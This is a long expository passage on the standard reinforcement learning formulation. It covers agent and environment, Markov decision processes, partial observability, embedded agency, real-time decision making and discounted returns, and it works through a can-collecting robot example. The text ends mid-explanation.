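# The reinforcement learning formulation: interaction, time, reward, and how much it covers

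## The agent, the environment and what is claimed for them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error how to act. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and it tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. In supervised learning, by contrast, a program studies examples that come with the right answer, such as labelled photographs, and learns to answer correctly on new cases. A reinforcement learner has no such examples. Richard Sutton, who founded the field with Andrew Barto, described the difference to Communications of the ACM as one between evaluative and instructive feedback, meaning that the learner finds out whether what it did was good or bad, but not what it should have done instead. Sutton and Barto won the 2024 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, for this work. Gams writes in *2024 ACM A.M. Turing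 Award* that the field has moved from the edge of AI research to its centre, most visibly through its part in training large language models.

The term "reinforcement learning" refers to both a kind of problem and the techniques for solving it. *Reinforcement Learning*, an influential 1996 survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, starts with the problem, in which an agent must learn how to behave through trial and error in an environment that changes as it acts. One way of writing that problem down has since become standard in textbooks.

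### The loop

The agent is whatever learns and makes decisions. The environment is everything outside the agent that responds to its actions. At each step of their interaction, the agent receives the current state, which is the information it uses to choose an action. One step after acting, it receives a reward, always a single number, along with a new state, and chooses again.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with an abstract exchange. An agent in state 65 has four possible actions. It takes action 2, receives 7 units of reward and moves to state 15. There it takes action 1, loses 4 units and returns to state 65. It takes action 2 again, but this time it receives 5 units and moves to state 44. The same action in the same state can therefore have different results. Kaelbling and colleagues assume that the probabilities of those results stay fixed over time, since otherwise old experience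 would be a poor guide to new choices. They admit that this assumption may disappoint readers who want learning machines precisely for changing conditions, but add that many of the algorithms work well enough when the change is slow.

The usual notation comes from Sutton and Barto, in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of their textbook. They number the steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and write Sₜ for the state at step t, Aₜ for the action the agent then takes, and Rₜ₊₁ for the reward that follows. Agent and environment together produce a sequence, or trajectory:

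S₀, A₀, R₁, S₁, A₁, R₂, S₂, A₂, R₃, …

The reward for action A₀ is written R₁, not R₀, because it arrives with the next state, S₁. Other authors call it R₀, which often confuses readers comparing papers.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. For each state s, it gives the probability π(a | s) of taking each available action a. A policy may put all the probability on one action, so that the agent always takes that action in that state. Learning means changing the policy based on experience. The aim is a policy that yields the most reward over the long run, usually with later rewards counting somewhat less than earlier ones.

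The environment has a rule of its own, the dynamics function:

p(s′, r | s, a) = Pr{Sₜ = s′, Rₜ = r | Sₜ₋₁ = s, Aₜ₋₁ = a}

p is the probability that the next state is s′ and the reward is r, given that the agent was in state s and took action a. For each s and a, these probabilities add up to 1 over all pairs of next state and reward. If they depend only on the current state and action, and not on anything earlier, the problem is a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP is finite if it has finitely many states, actions and rewards.

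Everything else about the environment follows from p. Summing p(s′, r | s, a) over all rewards gives the probability of moving from s to s′ under action a. Multiplying each possible reward by its probability and summing the products gives the expected reward for taking a in s.

### A robot that collects cans

Sutton and Barto illustrate this with a mobile robot that collects empty soda cans in an office and runs on a rechargeable battery. The agent makes only the high-level decision about what to do next, while other parts of the robot steer it and work its gripper. The agent bases its decision on which of two states the battery is in, high charge or low charge.

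In either state the agent can search for cans or wait for somebody to bring it one. When the battery is low, it can also go back to base and recharge. Recharging a full battery would be pointless, so the high state does not include that action. Searching brings in more cans than waiting but uses up charge, and a search that starts on a low battery may leave the robot stranded. Somebody then has to rescue it, and it starts again with a full battery.

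Sutton and Barto keep most of the quantities as letters, fixing only the reward of −3 for a rescue and a reward of 1 for each can. Suppose that every completed search yields exactly two cans and every wait exactly one, and put numbers on the battery's behaviour as well. The robot's whole world then fits in seven rows:

| State s | Action a | Next state s′ | Reward r | p(s′, r \| s, a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
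| high | search | high | 2 | 0.8 |
| high | search | low | 2 | 0.2 |
| high | wait | high | 1 | 1 |
| low | search | low | 2 | 0.6 |
| low | search | high | −3 | 0.4 |
| low | wait | low | 1 | 1 |
| low | recharge | high | 0 | 1 |

The fifth row describes the rescue. The robot collects no cans on that step and ends it with a high battery because its rescuers recharge it.

The low state shows why the agent has to look beyond the next reward. A search from low brings 2 with probability 0.6 and −3 with probability 0.4, so its expected reward is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0. Recharging also brings 0, while waiting brings 1. An agent that considered only the next reward would therefore wait, and it would keep waiting forever because waiting leaves the battery low. Recharging would return the robot to the high state, where a search brings 2 without any risk of a rescue.

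The table and a policy together fix the probability of any trajectory. Take a policy that always searches when the battery is high and, when it is low, waits or recharges with equal probability. Starting from high, one possible course of events is two searches, the second of which runs the battery down, and then a recharge:

high, search, 2, high, search, 2, low, recharge, 0, high

The trajectory's probability is 1 × 0.8 × 1 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.08. The factors come alternately from the policy (1, 1 and 0.5) and the environment (0.8, 0.2 and 1). Learning can change only the policy's factors. For example, an agent that always recharged when the battery was low would double the trajectory's probability to 0.16.

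Someone who has the table can calculate the best policy. The learner in a reinforcement learning problem does not normally have the table, so it must find a good policy using only the trajectory, which it receives one step at a time.

### Where the formulation came from

The idea of learning from reward comes from the psychology of animal learning. In 1911 the American psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed in his Law of Effect that an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response when satisfaction closely follows it, and less likely when discomfort does. The word "reinforcement" came into use for this strengthening of responses after the 1927 English translation of Ivan Pavlov's work on conditioned reflexes. By 1948 Alan Turing had sketched a machine that would learn from pleasure and pain signals in much the same way.

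The mathematics came from a field of engineering called optimal control. It studies how to steer a system, such as an aircraft or a chemical plant, to maximise or minimise some measure of the system's behaviour. In the 1950s Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming, a way of solving such problems that works out the value of each situation from the values of the situations that can follow it. He also introduced the Markov decision process, a version of the problem that includes chance. None of this involved learning, because dynamic programming starts from a complete description of the system, the equivalent of the robot's table.

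Chris Watkins, whose 1989 thesis did much to join the two traditions, recalls in *Turing Award 2025* that he met Sutton at a workshop in California in 1987 and, on the flight home, read a 1983 paper by Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson on learning to balance a pole. The algorithm was simple and seemed unrelated to any existing theory. Watkins looked for a theory in the library of his employer, Philips, and found a 1962 book on dynamic programming by Bellman and Stuart Dreyfus. The book assumed that the whole MDP was known. Watkins wondered what would happen to a small animal or agent "living inside an MDP" that did not know its structure and could explore it only one state at a time. On this view, reinforcement learning is dynamic programming done piecemeal, from experience, and Watkins found that the pole-balancing method fitted it well.

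The vocabulary still reflects the field's mixed origins. *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker* (Sutton, 2022) lists equivalent terms from other disciplines. Psychologists speak of an organism that receives stimuli and makes responses, and control engineers of a controller that sends control signals to a plant. Psychologists used "reward" mainly for an object or event that pleased the animal. The narrower sense, a number that the agent receives, seems to date from work on Markov decision processes in the 1960s.

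### Three claims of generality

Researchers make large claims for this formulation, one about problems, another about goals and another about methods. These claims are easy to confuse, but they need different evidence, and a person could accept any one of them and doubt the others.

Sutton and Barto propose that "any problem of learning goal-directed behavior can be reduced to three signals" passing between agent and environment, whatever the machinery or the objective. The signals are states, actions and rewards, and Sutton and Barto give widely different examples of them. For a vat of bacteria that makes a useful chemical, the state is a list of sensor readings and ingredients, the action is a target temperature and stirring rate, and the reward is the rate of production. For a robot arm that moves objects, the actions might be voltages sent to the motors, and the reward might be 1 for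 each object put in place, with a small penalty for jerky movement. An action can also be a decision about whether to go to graduate school.

People often repeat the sentence about three signals without the next one, in which Sutton and Barto concede that the framework "may not be sufficient to represent all decision-learning problems usefully" and say only that it has proved widely useful and applicable. The word "usefully" leaves open the possibility that a problem could fit the framework in principle but gain nothing from being expressed that way. On the next page, they ask students in an exercise whether the framework is adequate for all goal-directed learning tasks and whether they can think of clear exceptions.

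Later authors state the claim about problems slightly differently. Sutton calls the interface "general, natural, and widely assumed" across the natural sciences and engineering, which is partly a statement about how many disciplines have adopted it. In that version, the agent receives observations, which may be incomplete, instead of states. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, also starts from observations and treats the MDP as a simplification for the case where the observations reveal the environment's full state. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook covering classical methods through language models, uses the same basic symbols throughout and adds others where newer systems need them, for instance for rewards based on people's preferences.

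The claim about goals is called the reward hypothesis. It holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes "can be well thought of" as maximizing the expected value of the sum of a single number received over time. Taha, in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, dates it to Sutton in 2004. In the can-collecting example, the robot's owner wants cans and does not want rescues, and the reward of −3 puts both wishes on one scale, where a rescue cancels out exactly three cans. The hypothesis is that some such scale can capture any goal. The hypothesis does not follow from the claim about problems. An owner could be content with the three signals and still care about the robot's worst week more than its average, and it is unclear whether some other choice of rewards could express that wish as an expected sum. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out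 the conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold.

Sutton and Barto write that "almost all" reinforcement learning algorithms involve estimating value functions, and Sutton repeated this in 2022. A value function gives the total reward the agent can expect from a state onwards, or from taking a particular action in a state. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) makes the weaker claim that "numerous" algorithms centre on estimating values accurately.

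This last claim is about what researchers have built, so it could fail even if the other two were true. Kaelbling and colleagues described two main strategies for solving reinforcement learning problems, and only one estimates the worth of actions in particular states. The other searches directly among ways of behaving for one that does well. In 1996 they thought it was not yet clear which strategy was better in which circumstances, though they devoted nearly all of their survey to the one that estimates worth. The robot is simple enough for either. It has two options when the battery is high and three when it is low, which makes six policies, not counting those that choose at random. Its owner could run each policy for a month and keep the one with the highest total reward, without estimating what a high or a low battery is worth.

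## The boundary between agent and environment, and what counts as a state

In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. The can-collecting robot's motors, gripper, sensors and battery therefore all belong to the environment. The agent can choose whether to search or wait, but not how much charge a search will use or whether the gripper will close on a can. By the same rule, a person's muscles, skeleton and sense organs are part of the environment, so the boundary usually lies somewhere inside the body.

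The reward calculation also lies outside the agent, even if the robot's own computer counts the cans. Sutton and Barto place it there because the reward defines the task. An agent that could set its reward to any value would have no task left (a later section covers agents that interfere with their reward). The agent may still know exactly how the reward depends on its actions, because the boundary marks the limit of its control, not of its knowledge. Similarly, a person can know everything about how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it.

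One machine can contain several agents, each with its own boundary. The robot's decision to search is an action for the agent that monitors the battery. If the robot's navigation system also learned from reward, it would be a second agent, and the decision to search would be part of its state.

### Where to draw the line

In an exercise, Sutton and Barto ask where the boundary between agent and environment lies when someone drives a car. The actions could be movements of the accelerator, brake and steering wheel, where the body meets the machine. They could also be defined further out, as the torques the tyres apply to the road, or further in, as the muscle twitches that move the driver's limbs. At a much higher level, they could be choices of where to drive. Sutton and Barto ask whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one of these, and they leave the question open in the chapter.

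What the agent can change arbitrarily depends on what one has chosen to call its actions, so the rule about arbitrary change does not by itself settle where the boundary lies. The choice of actions also affects how much the agent has to learn. A driver whose actions are muscle twitches must learn to work the pedals. If the actions are destinations, the pedals and the skill of working them belong to the environment, and something other than the agent must already have that skill. A taxi company deciding where to send its cars would sensibly choose destinations. Sutton and Barto say that, in practice, choosing the states, actions and rewards for a particular task fixes the boundary.

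Moving the boundary can change the theory without changing the learner's behaviour. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, considers programs that learn to play Atari video games. Their designers commonly shrink the screen image before feeding it to a neural network, and one can count the shrinking as part of the environment or the agent. The program plays identically either way. But the value function it is supposed to learn assigns a number to each state, and the state is the small image if the shrinking belongs to the environment and the full image if it belongs to the agent.

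Jiang's smallest example has two equally likely situations, A and B, and only one possible action, which earns a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. The learner's only candidate value function assigns 0.5 to both. If A and B count as different states, this candidate is wrong about both, and a standard theorem guarantees only that the average reward will be at least −0.5, which is useless when no reward is below 0. If the boundary is drawn so that the agent receives a single state with a random reward, the candidate is exactly right and the theorem guarantees 0.5, even though the learner and its data are the same. Jiang addresses this by proving guarantees for a representative algorithm using only assumptions whose truth doesn't depend on where the boundary is drawn.

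### The Markov property

A state has the Markov property if, once the state and action are known, nothing earlier helps to predict the next state and reward:

Pr{Sₜ₊₁ = s′, Rₜ₊₁ = r | Sₜ, Aₜ} = Pr{Sₜ₊₁ = s′, Rₜ₊₁ = r | S₀, A₀, R₁, …, Sₜ, Aₜ}

Sutton and Barto advise reading the Markov property as a restriction on the state, not as a requirement that the world have no memory. The state must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future, so if events from long ago still affect the future, the state must include more. A designer can therefore break the Markov property without changing the world, by leaving some of this information out of the state.

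Suppose the robot's battery gauge fails, so that at every step the agent observes only that the robot is running. Because the agent cannot tell when recharging would be pointless, it may now recharge at any time. Recharging a full battery gives a reward of 0 and changes nothing. All the other numbers stay the same.

The robot should search when its battery is high and recharge when it is low, but the current observation is the same in both cases. The best policy that uses only this observation is to search every time. Over a long run, that policy averages 1.33 units of reward per step, compared with 1.67 for a robot that can read its gauge and recharges whenever the battery is low. The observation also fails the Markov test. Just after a recharge, the next search has no chance of ending in a rescue, but after one search, the next has a chance of 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, even though the agent observes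 nothing different.

The repair is to remember. What matters about the past is how likely it makes a high battery, so the agent can keep that probability, b, in place of the whole record. Such a probability distribution over the possible states is a belief. After a recharge or a rescue, b is 1, and waiting leaves it unchanged. After a search that brings 2 units, Bayes' rule gives

b′ = 0.8b / (0.6 + 0.4b)

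The numerator is the probability that the battery was high and stayed high. The denominator is the total probability of receiving 2 units, which is certain from a high battery and has probability 0.6 from a low one. Starting from a full charge, the belief falls like this:

| Searches since the last full charge, with no rescue | Probability that the battery is high | Chance that the next search ends in a rescue |
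|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 0.18 |

The belief b has the Markov property because b and the action determine the probabilities of each reward and next value of b. The belief can therefore serve as the state of a new MDP. The best policy in that MDP is to recharge after six searches in a row without a rescue. This policy yields about 1.35 units per step, barely more than searching every time. Memory restores the Markov property but does not replace the gauge, because a successful search looks the same to the agent whether the battery is high or low.

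### Hidden states and whole histories

Without its gauge, the robot faces a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The environment moves through hidden states by the same kind of rule as in an MDP, but at each step the agent receives only an observation, Oₜ, which carries partial or noisy information about the state. This description comes from *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of applications that involve people.

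This realism makes the problem harder. In an MDP with discounted rewards, there is always a best policy that depends only on the current state and never changes over time. The robot with a gauge has two states, so its owner can list every such policy. Without the gauge there are still two battery levels, but the beliefs run 1, 0.8, 0.70, 0.63 and so on, approaching 0.5 but never reaching it, so the new MDP has infinitely many states. Calculating those beliefs also requires the probabilities 0.8 and 0.6 from the robot's table, which a learner does not normally have.

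The number of states can depend on the agent as well as the environment. In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) count two histories as the same state of the environment if they give the same predictions of future observations for every possible series of future actions. For the robot, a recharge followed by a successful search is equivalent to a rescue, a wait and a successful search, because both leave b at 0.8.

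Baltieri and colleagues give the example of a hidden bit, 0 or 1, that the agent sees only through noise. One action resets the bit by tossing a fair coin, and the other holds it fixed. Because an agent can hold the bit for any length of time and keep gathering evidence, a full model of this tiny environment needs infinitely many states. But if the agent is a simple controller that never holds the bit more than twice before resetting it, five states are enough to predict everything the controller and environment will do together. Similarly, a robot that always recharged after two searches would have only three beliefs, 1, 0.8 and 0.70. A compact state learned from one agent's experience may therefore describe the world only as that agent uses it, and may not predict what would happen under a different policy.

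An even more general formulation has no hidden states. Gazi and colleagues begin with an environment in which each state and reward may depend on the entire history, and they note that one can always call the history itself the state. This satisfies the Markov property automatically because the state includes everything about the past, but it is close to useless without further assumptions. The robot without a gauge has four possible combinations of action and reward at each step, so there are up to 4²⁰, or about a trillion, histories of twenty steps. Because the history grows at every step, the agent is never in the same state twice, and it can learn from experience only if it can treat different histories as alike.

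*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the value of a policy as the expected discounted reward given the history so far, rather than the current state, and this value still obeys a recursive identity. The best-known agent that works from its full history is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed as an ideal of general intelligence. It considers every computable environment that fits its history, gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that under some assumptions AIXI does reasonably well in all computable environments, but that no computer could run it.

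Working systems use an imperfect summary of the agent's history. Sutton uses the term "subjective state" for the summary an agent computes from its observations and actions to make choices and predictions. The agent should be able to update it from the previous summary, the latest observation and the latest action, without going back over the whole history. For an Atari game, the summary may be the last four video frames and the most recent action, though four frames may not contain everything relevant. In other systems, it is the changing activity of a recurrent neural network, which feeds its own output back into itself. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies more than 2,000 publications on reinforcement learning environments. It observes that many newer environments, particularly those involving language, memory or software tools, violate the Markov assumption,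 and it treats the MDP as a convenient abstraction rather than a requirement.

### Agents inside the world

Every version so far keeps the agent outside the environment, with signals passing between them. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to someone playing a video game. The player sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, and nothing in the game can alter the player's brain. A real agent is part of the world it acts on. It is smaller than that world, so it cannot hold a complete model of it, and the world can damage or change the agent's parts.

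An agent that is part of the world it reasons about can have trouble with even very easy decisions. Suppose it may take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. It may know enough about its own program to be certain that it will take the $10. To compare the options, it must also ask what would happen if it took the $5, but it gives that event a probability of zero, so the usual formula for a conditional probability divides zero by zero. Demski and Garrabrant also describe an agent that searches for proofs about the results of its actions. Given enough time, it takes the $5 because it has proved that taking the $10 would bring nothing. The proof is valid because the agent does not take the $10, and in logic a false condition implies anything. An MDP avoids these problems by treating the action as a free input.

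It is less clear how badly the standard designs fail when the agent is part of its environment. According to *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), researchers have usually assumed without proof that the most direct way of embedding AIXI would not work. The paper analyses such a variant, "joint AIXI", and reports both positive and negative results. For the can-collecting robot, treating the agent as separate from its environment does no harm, since neither searching nor waiting affects the computer that chooses between them. The assumption matters more when an agent can alter its own hardware, or when others in its environment try to predict it.

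Other learners cause a more everyday difficulty. If a second can-collecting robot is put in the office and both robots learn, the first will find fewer cans on each search as the second finds out where people leave them. The first robot's table of probabilities will go out of date even though its own behaviour and the office are the same. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that standard methods handle this badly because they improve a policy against past data, and the other learners have changed since then. An agent should predict how the others will change. But the others may also be predicting how it will change, so Meulemans and colleagues have each agent predict its own actions along with everything else.

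The twin prisoner's dilemma shows one consequence. Two copies of a program must each cooperate or defect. Each gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get more if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that treats its action as a free input defects, while one that includes itself in its predictions expects its copy to choose as it does, and so cooperates. Decision theorists have long disputed whether that is rational. Causal decision theorists argue that the choice has no effect on the copy, so the agent should ignore what the choice reveals about it. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents settle into a kind of equilibrium if the true account of the world, agents included, is among the hypotheses the agents start with. They show that this condition can be met, but only for idealised agents based on AIXI.

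### Learning from somebody else's actions

The dynamics function p(s′, r | s, a) gives the probability of the next state s′ and reward r given state s and action a. Here "given action a" could mean observing that somebody took the action or taking it oneself. The difference does not matter in the ordinary loop, because the agent chooses its actions using only what it observes. It can matter a great deal when an agent learns from records of what others did.

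Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, describe a clinic with two treatments, 0 and 1. Age affects both recovery and the doctors' choice of treatment, but the records do not include it. Age is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, with patients spread evenly along it. The doctors give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth, those at 0.8 or above, and treatment 1 to everybody else. Patients on treatment 0 recover if their age is below 0.4. Treatment 1 is slightly worse, so its cutoff for recovery is lower, say 0.3.

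Forty per cent of patients would recover if everybody received treatment 0, and 30 per cent if everybody received treatment 1. In the records, however, treatment 1 looks better. Nobody who received treatment 0 recovered, because all of those patients were too old to recover on either treatment, while 0.3 / 0.8 = 37.5 per cent of those who received treatment 1 recovered. A learner that treated these frequencies as the effects of its own actions would choose the worse treatment, and more records of the same kind would make it more confident in that choice.

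Bareinboim and colleagues conclude that an MDP's transition probabilities and rewards are an incomplete description, because they do not specify whether the probabilities come from watching or from acting. They propose describing the environment by its causal mechanisms, including hidden influences such as age, from which both sets of probabilities follow. As with the missing battery gauge, the learner's state lacks something relevant, in this case the patient's age, which the doctors knew. But adding age to the records would not be enough, because no two patients of the same age received different treatments, so the learner still could not tell which treatment was better. An agent that assigned the treatments at random would soon find out. The objection therefore applies mainly to learning from logged data, and much less to the trial-and-error loop.

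### A model of the environment but none of the agent

Most of these difficulties concern the agent, which the formulation describes much less fully than the environment. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) criticize the field for its "environment spotlight". Researchers have a standard mathematical model of an environment, the MDP, but no agreed model of an agent. If asked for one, they might name a popular algorithm such as Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state, but that is only one example of an agent. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan think this gap makes it hard to state precisely how major families of agents differ, and harder still to study the boundary or the effects of limited computing power.

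A policy alone is an incomplete model of an agent. Gazi and colleagues allow a policy to depend on the whole history, so even a learning algorithm counts as a policy, since it turns past experience into probabilities for the next action. This definition describes every possible agent equally well, but it leaves out how much an agent can remember or compute and what the agent is trying to do.

Baltieri and colleagues make the idea more exact by applying the same test to the agent as to the environment. Two histories put the agent in the same state if they lead to the same predictions of its future actions for any future observations. By this definition, the robot that recharges after six searches without a rescue needs only seven states, one for each count from 0 to 6, however complicated the office is. The definition gives a minimal mathematical model of the agent, but it does not include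 a goal, so a thermostat would have such a model too.

Sutton had made a more concrete proposal two years before the complaint, and Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan cite it as a call they are echoing. His "common model" has four parts, chosen because several disciplines already use them:

- Perception turns observations and actions into the subjective state.
- The reactive policy picks an action quickly from that state.
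- The value function estimates the reward to come.
- The transition model predicts which states would follow from various actions, so that the agent can plan by trying them out in simulation.

Sutton admits that few agents have all four in developed form. He also lists what the model omits, including exploration, curiosity and any explicit role for predicting observations other than reward. The model describes a typical design in words and a diagram, so it does not supply the general mathematical object that Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan want. It also includes a value function, which is a contested choice. A robot whose owner tries all six policies and keeps the best has no value function, yet it still chooses actions in pursuit of reward.

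In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) ask whether there is a fact about what counts as an agent at all. They start from four conditions that philosophers have proposed: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does in pursuit of that goal. They argue that each condition can be judged only relative to a frame, a choice that the system itself does not dictate. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be described as having the goal of 20 degrees, and a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill. Dismissing such goals as meaningless requires a further principle, such as whether the description helps to predict anything. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave the mathematics of these frames to later work. If they are right, a standard model of the agent would have to come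 with a stated frame, much as a measurement of speed does. That would be a smaller loss than it sounds, since the driving exercise already requires such a choice.

Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, seek a definition of agency that does not depend on an observer. In their view, an agent whose reward comes from an engineer has only a borrowed goal. Animals get their goals from evolution, but evolution needs organisms that already maintain and reproduce themselves, so they look for the beginnings of agency in chemistry. Their minimal case is a set of molecules that speed up one another's production and also produce a container that encloses them. Either process would run itself down alone, but together they rebuild the whole after damage. This system makes its own boundary, and whether it succeeds or fails at persisting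 does not depend on an observer.

Hamidi and Deacon do not claim to have shown how this applies to brains, and they offer no equations to compare with the MDP. Their standard would also exclude most of what the field studies. The can-collecting robot recharges its battery only because its owner set a penalty of −3 for being rescued, so on their account it has no agency of its own.

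## Time steps, episodes and discounting

Each numbered step in the loop marks a decision, and the formulation doesn't fix how long a step lasts. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto allow a step to be any stage of decision making and acting. They use discrete steps for simplicity and note that many of the same ideas extend to continuous time.

A policy that earns more reward per time step than another can earn less per minute. Suppose the can-collecting robot takes ten minutes to search or wait and an hour to recharge. If it searches when its battery is high and recharges when it is low, it makes five searches on average between recharges. It then averages ten cans in six steps, or 1.67 per step, but those steps take 110 minutes, so it collects 0.91 cans every ten minutes. A robot that always waits collects one can per ten-minute step, which is fewer per step but more per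 hour. An owner who cares about cans per hour has to include the durations of the actions in the problem.

### When the world does not wait

The basic model also leaves out the time the agent takes to choose. The environment produces a state and stays in it until the agent acts. This is accurate for chess without a clock but not for driving. Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, call it unrealistic to assume the environment can be paused. In their version, the environment keeps changing at its own rate, and a preset default action, such as doing nothing, applies whenever the agent has not yet chosen.

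They measure the loss as regret, the reward an agent misses compared with the best possible policy. Regret in real time has three parts. The first comes from having to learn, and also occurs in the ordinary model. The second comes from inaction. An agent that needs five frames of a video game to choose an action takes the default action in four frames out of five. In the worst case this regret continues to build up at the same rate forever, however much the agent learns. The third comes from delay, because the situation may have changed by the time an action takes effect.

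More computing power can remove the inaction. Five copies of the agent, started one frame apart, can together supply an action for every frame, although each action responds to the game as it was five frames earlier. This delay does no harm if the game is fully predictable. In tests on Atari games, Riemer and colleagues found that large, slow networks could still beat human players at Krull, which is fairly predictable, but had great difficulty staying at human level in Boxing, where the opponent behaves randomly.

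Physical robots have little time to choose each action. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a robot that chose ten actions a second and worked well with a total delay of about 40 milliseconds, including 5 milliseconds to choose the action. When the researchers artificially increased the time to choose to 60 milliseconds, the robot's movements became jittery and its performance fell substantially.

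Language models that reason at length before acting have a more severe version of the problem. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a small language model to play Frogger, in which a frog must cross lanes of moving cars, and Snake. They measured time in tokens, the short pieces of text that the model generates as it reasons. If the game advances every 50 tokens, the model has to act within 50 tokens or miss its turn. One agent trained in a game that waited for it. A second also trained under a cap, which forced it to act before each update. A third trained in real time, with the game speeding up gradually and new observations arriving while the model was still reasoning. The percentages below are for a Frogger task that none of them had practised, in which the frog must cross the road and return:

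| Tokens between game updates | Won after training in a waiting game | Won with capped reasoning | Won after real-time training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 49.2 | 97.2 | 94.6 |
| 200 | 8.0 | 27.8 | 91.8 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 27.3 | 88.3 |
| 50 | 0.0 | 24.2 | 69.3 |

The first agent lost only when a car hit the frog while the model was still computing its next move, never because it chose a bad one. Across all the tasks in both games, this agent lost at least 97 per cent of its reward under high time pressure. The capped agent always acted in time, but it reasoned too briefly and moved into traffic. Schneider and colleagues tested only one model, in simple two-dimensional games, and gradually speeding up the game, as they did, requires control over the clock, which nobody has in the physical world. Still, the first column is strong evidence that a policy can be excellent in the standard model and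 useless in the same game played in real time.

### Actions that last several steps

Waiting and thinking take time, and so do many of the things people would naturally call a single action. The usual way to handle this is the options framework, which Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced in 1999. An option has three parts, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets them out:

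- the set of states in which the option can start
- a policy that chooses the actions while the option is running
- a rule giving the probability that the option stops in each state it reaches

For the robot, "search until the battery is low" is an option. It can start when the battery is high, its policy is to search, and it stops when the battery becomes low. It lasts five steps on average but may last one or twenty. An ordinary action is an option that always lasts one step.

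An agent that chooses among options makes decisions at irregular intervals, so its decision process is semi-Markov, meaning that the time between decisions can be random. Sutton, Precup and Singh proved that choosing among any fixed set of options in any MDP, and running each until it stops, is a semi-Markov decision process. *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making* (2022) quotes the theorem. The MDP formulation can therefore accommodate actions that last many time steps without a new theory.

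The same device can handle the time an agent spends thinking. In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) gave an agent options lasting one to four frames. During a longer option, a quick reflex policy plays the game while a slower planning program works out a better move for the last frame. A small network learns which option to choose. The agent scored 2,370 in Pac-Man, compared with 2,149 for the best fixed amount of planning, and 45.6 against 27.6 in a real-time version of Tetris. In Pac-Man, it learned to plan when the ghosts were far away and to react at once when one was near. The planner needs a perfect simulator of the game, so these results may not carry over to settings without one.

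This design leaves the MDP and its rewards unchanged. It changes the agent from a function that returns an action instantly into a procedure that takes time to run. Real time is therefore a serious objection to how researchers usually train and test agents, but a weaker one to the three signals themselves.

### Adding up the rewards

The agent tries to maximize the expected return. The return Gₜ is a total of the rewards received after step t, and its exact definition depends on whether the task ends.

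Some tasks divide naturally into episodes, such as games or trips through a maze. Each episode ends in a terminal state, and the next begins from a standard starting state, or one drawn from a fixed distribution, however the last one ended. If the final step is T, the return is a plain sum:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + Rₜ₊₂ + … + R_T

A continuing task, such as controlling a chemical plant, has no final step, and a plain sum may be infinite. A robot that waits forever and one that searches and recharges forever would both collect infinitely many cans, so the sum could not show which was better. The usual remedy is to multiply rewards by a discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, once for each further step of delay:

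Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

If γ is 0, only the next reward counts. The closer γ is to 1, the more distant rewards count. As long as γ is below 1 and the rewards stay within fixed limits, the total is finite.

Every term after the first contains γ, so one can take it outside a bracket:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γ(Rₜ₊₂ + γRₜ₊₃ + γ²Rₜ₊₄ + …) = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁

The bracketed term is the return from the next step, so returns are easy to calculate backwards. Suppose the robot's shift ends after four steps with rewards of 2, 2, −3 and 2, and γ is 0.9. No rewards follow the shift, so G₄ = 0. Then G₃ = 2, G₂ = −3 + 0.9 × 2 = −1.2, G₁ = 2 − 0.9 × 1.2 = 0.92, and G₀ = 2 + 0.9 × 0.92 ≈ 2.83.

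The same identity gives the return for a constant reward. A robot that waits forever receives 1 at every step, and its future always looks the same, so its return is the same number G at every step. Hence G = 1 + γG, which gives

G = 1 / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.9 this is 10, and with γ at 0.99 it is 100.

Applying the identity k times covers an option that lasts k steps. The rewards during the option receive their usual discounts, and everything after it is multiplied by γᵏ:

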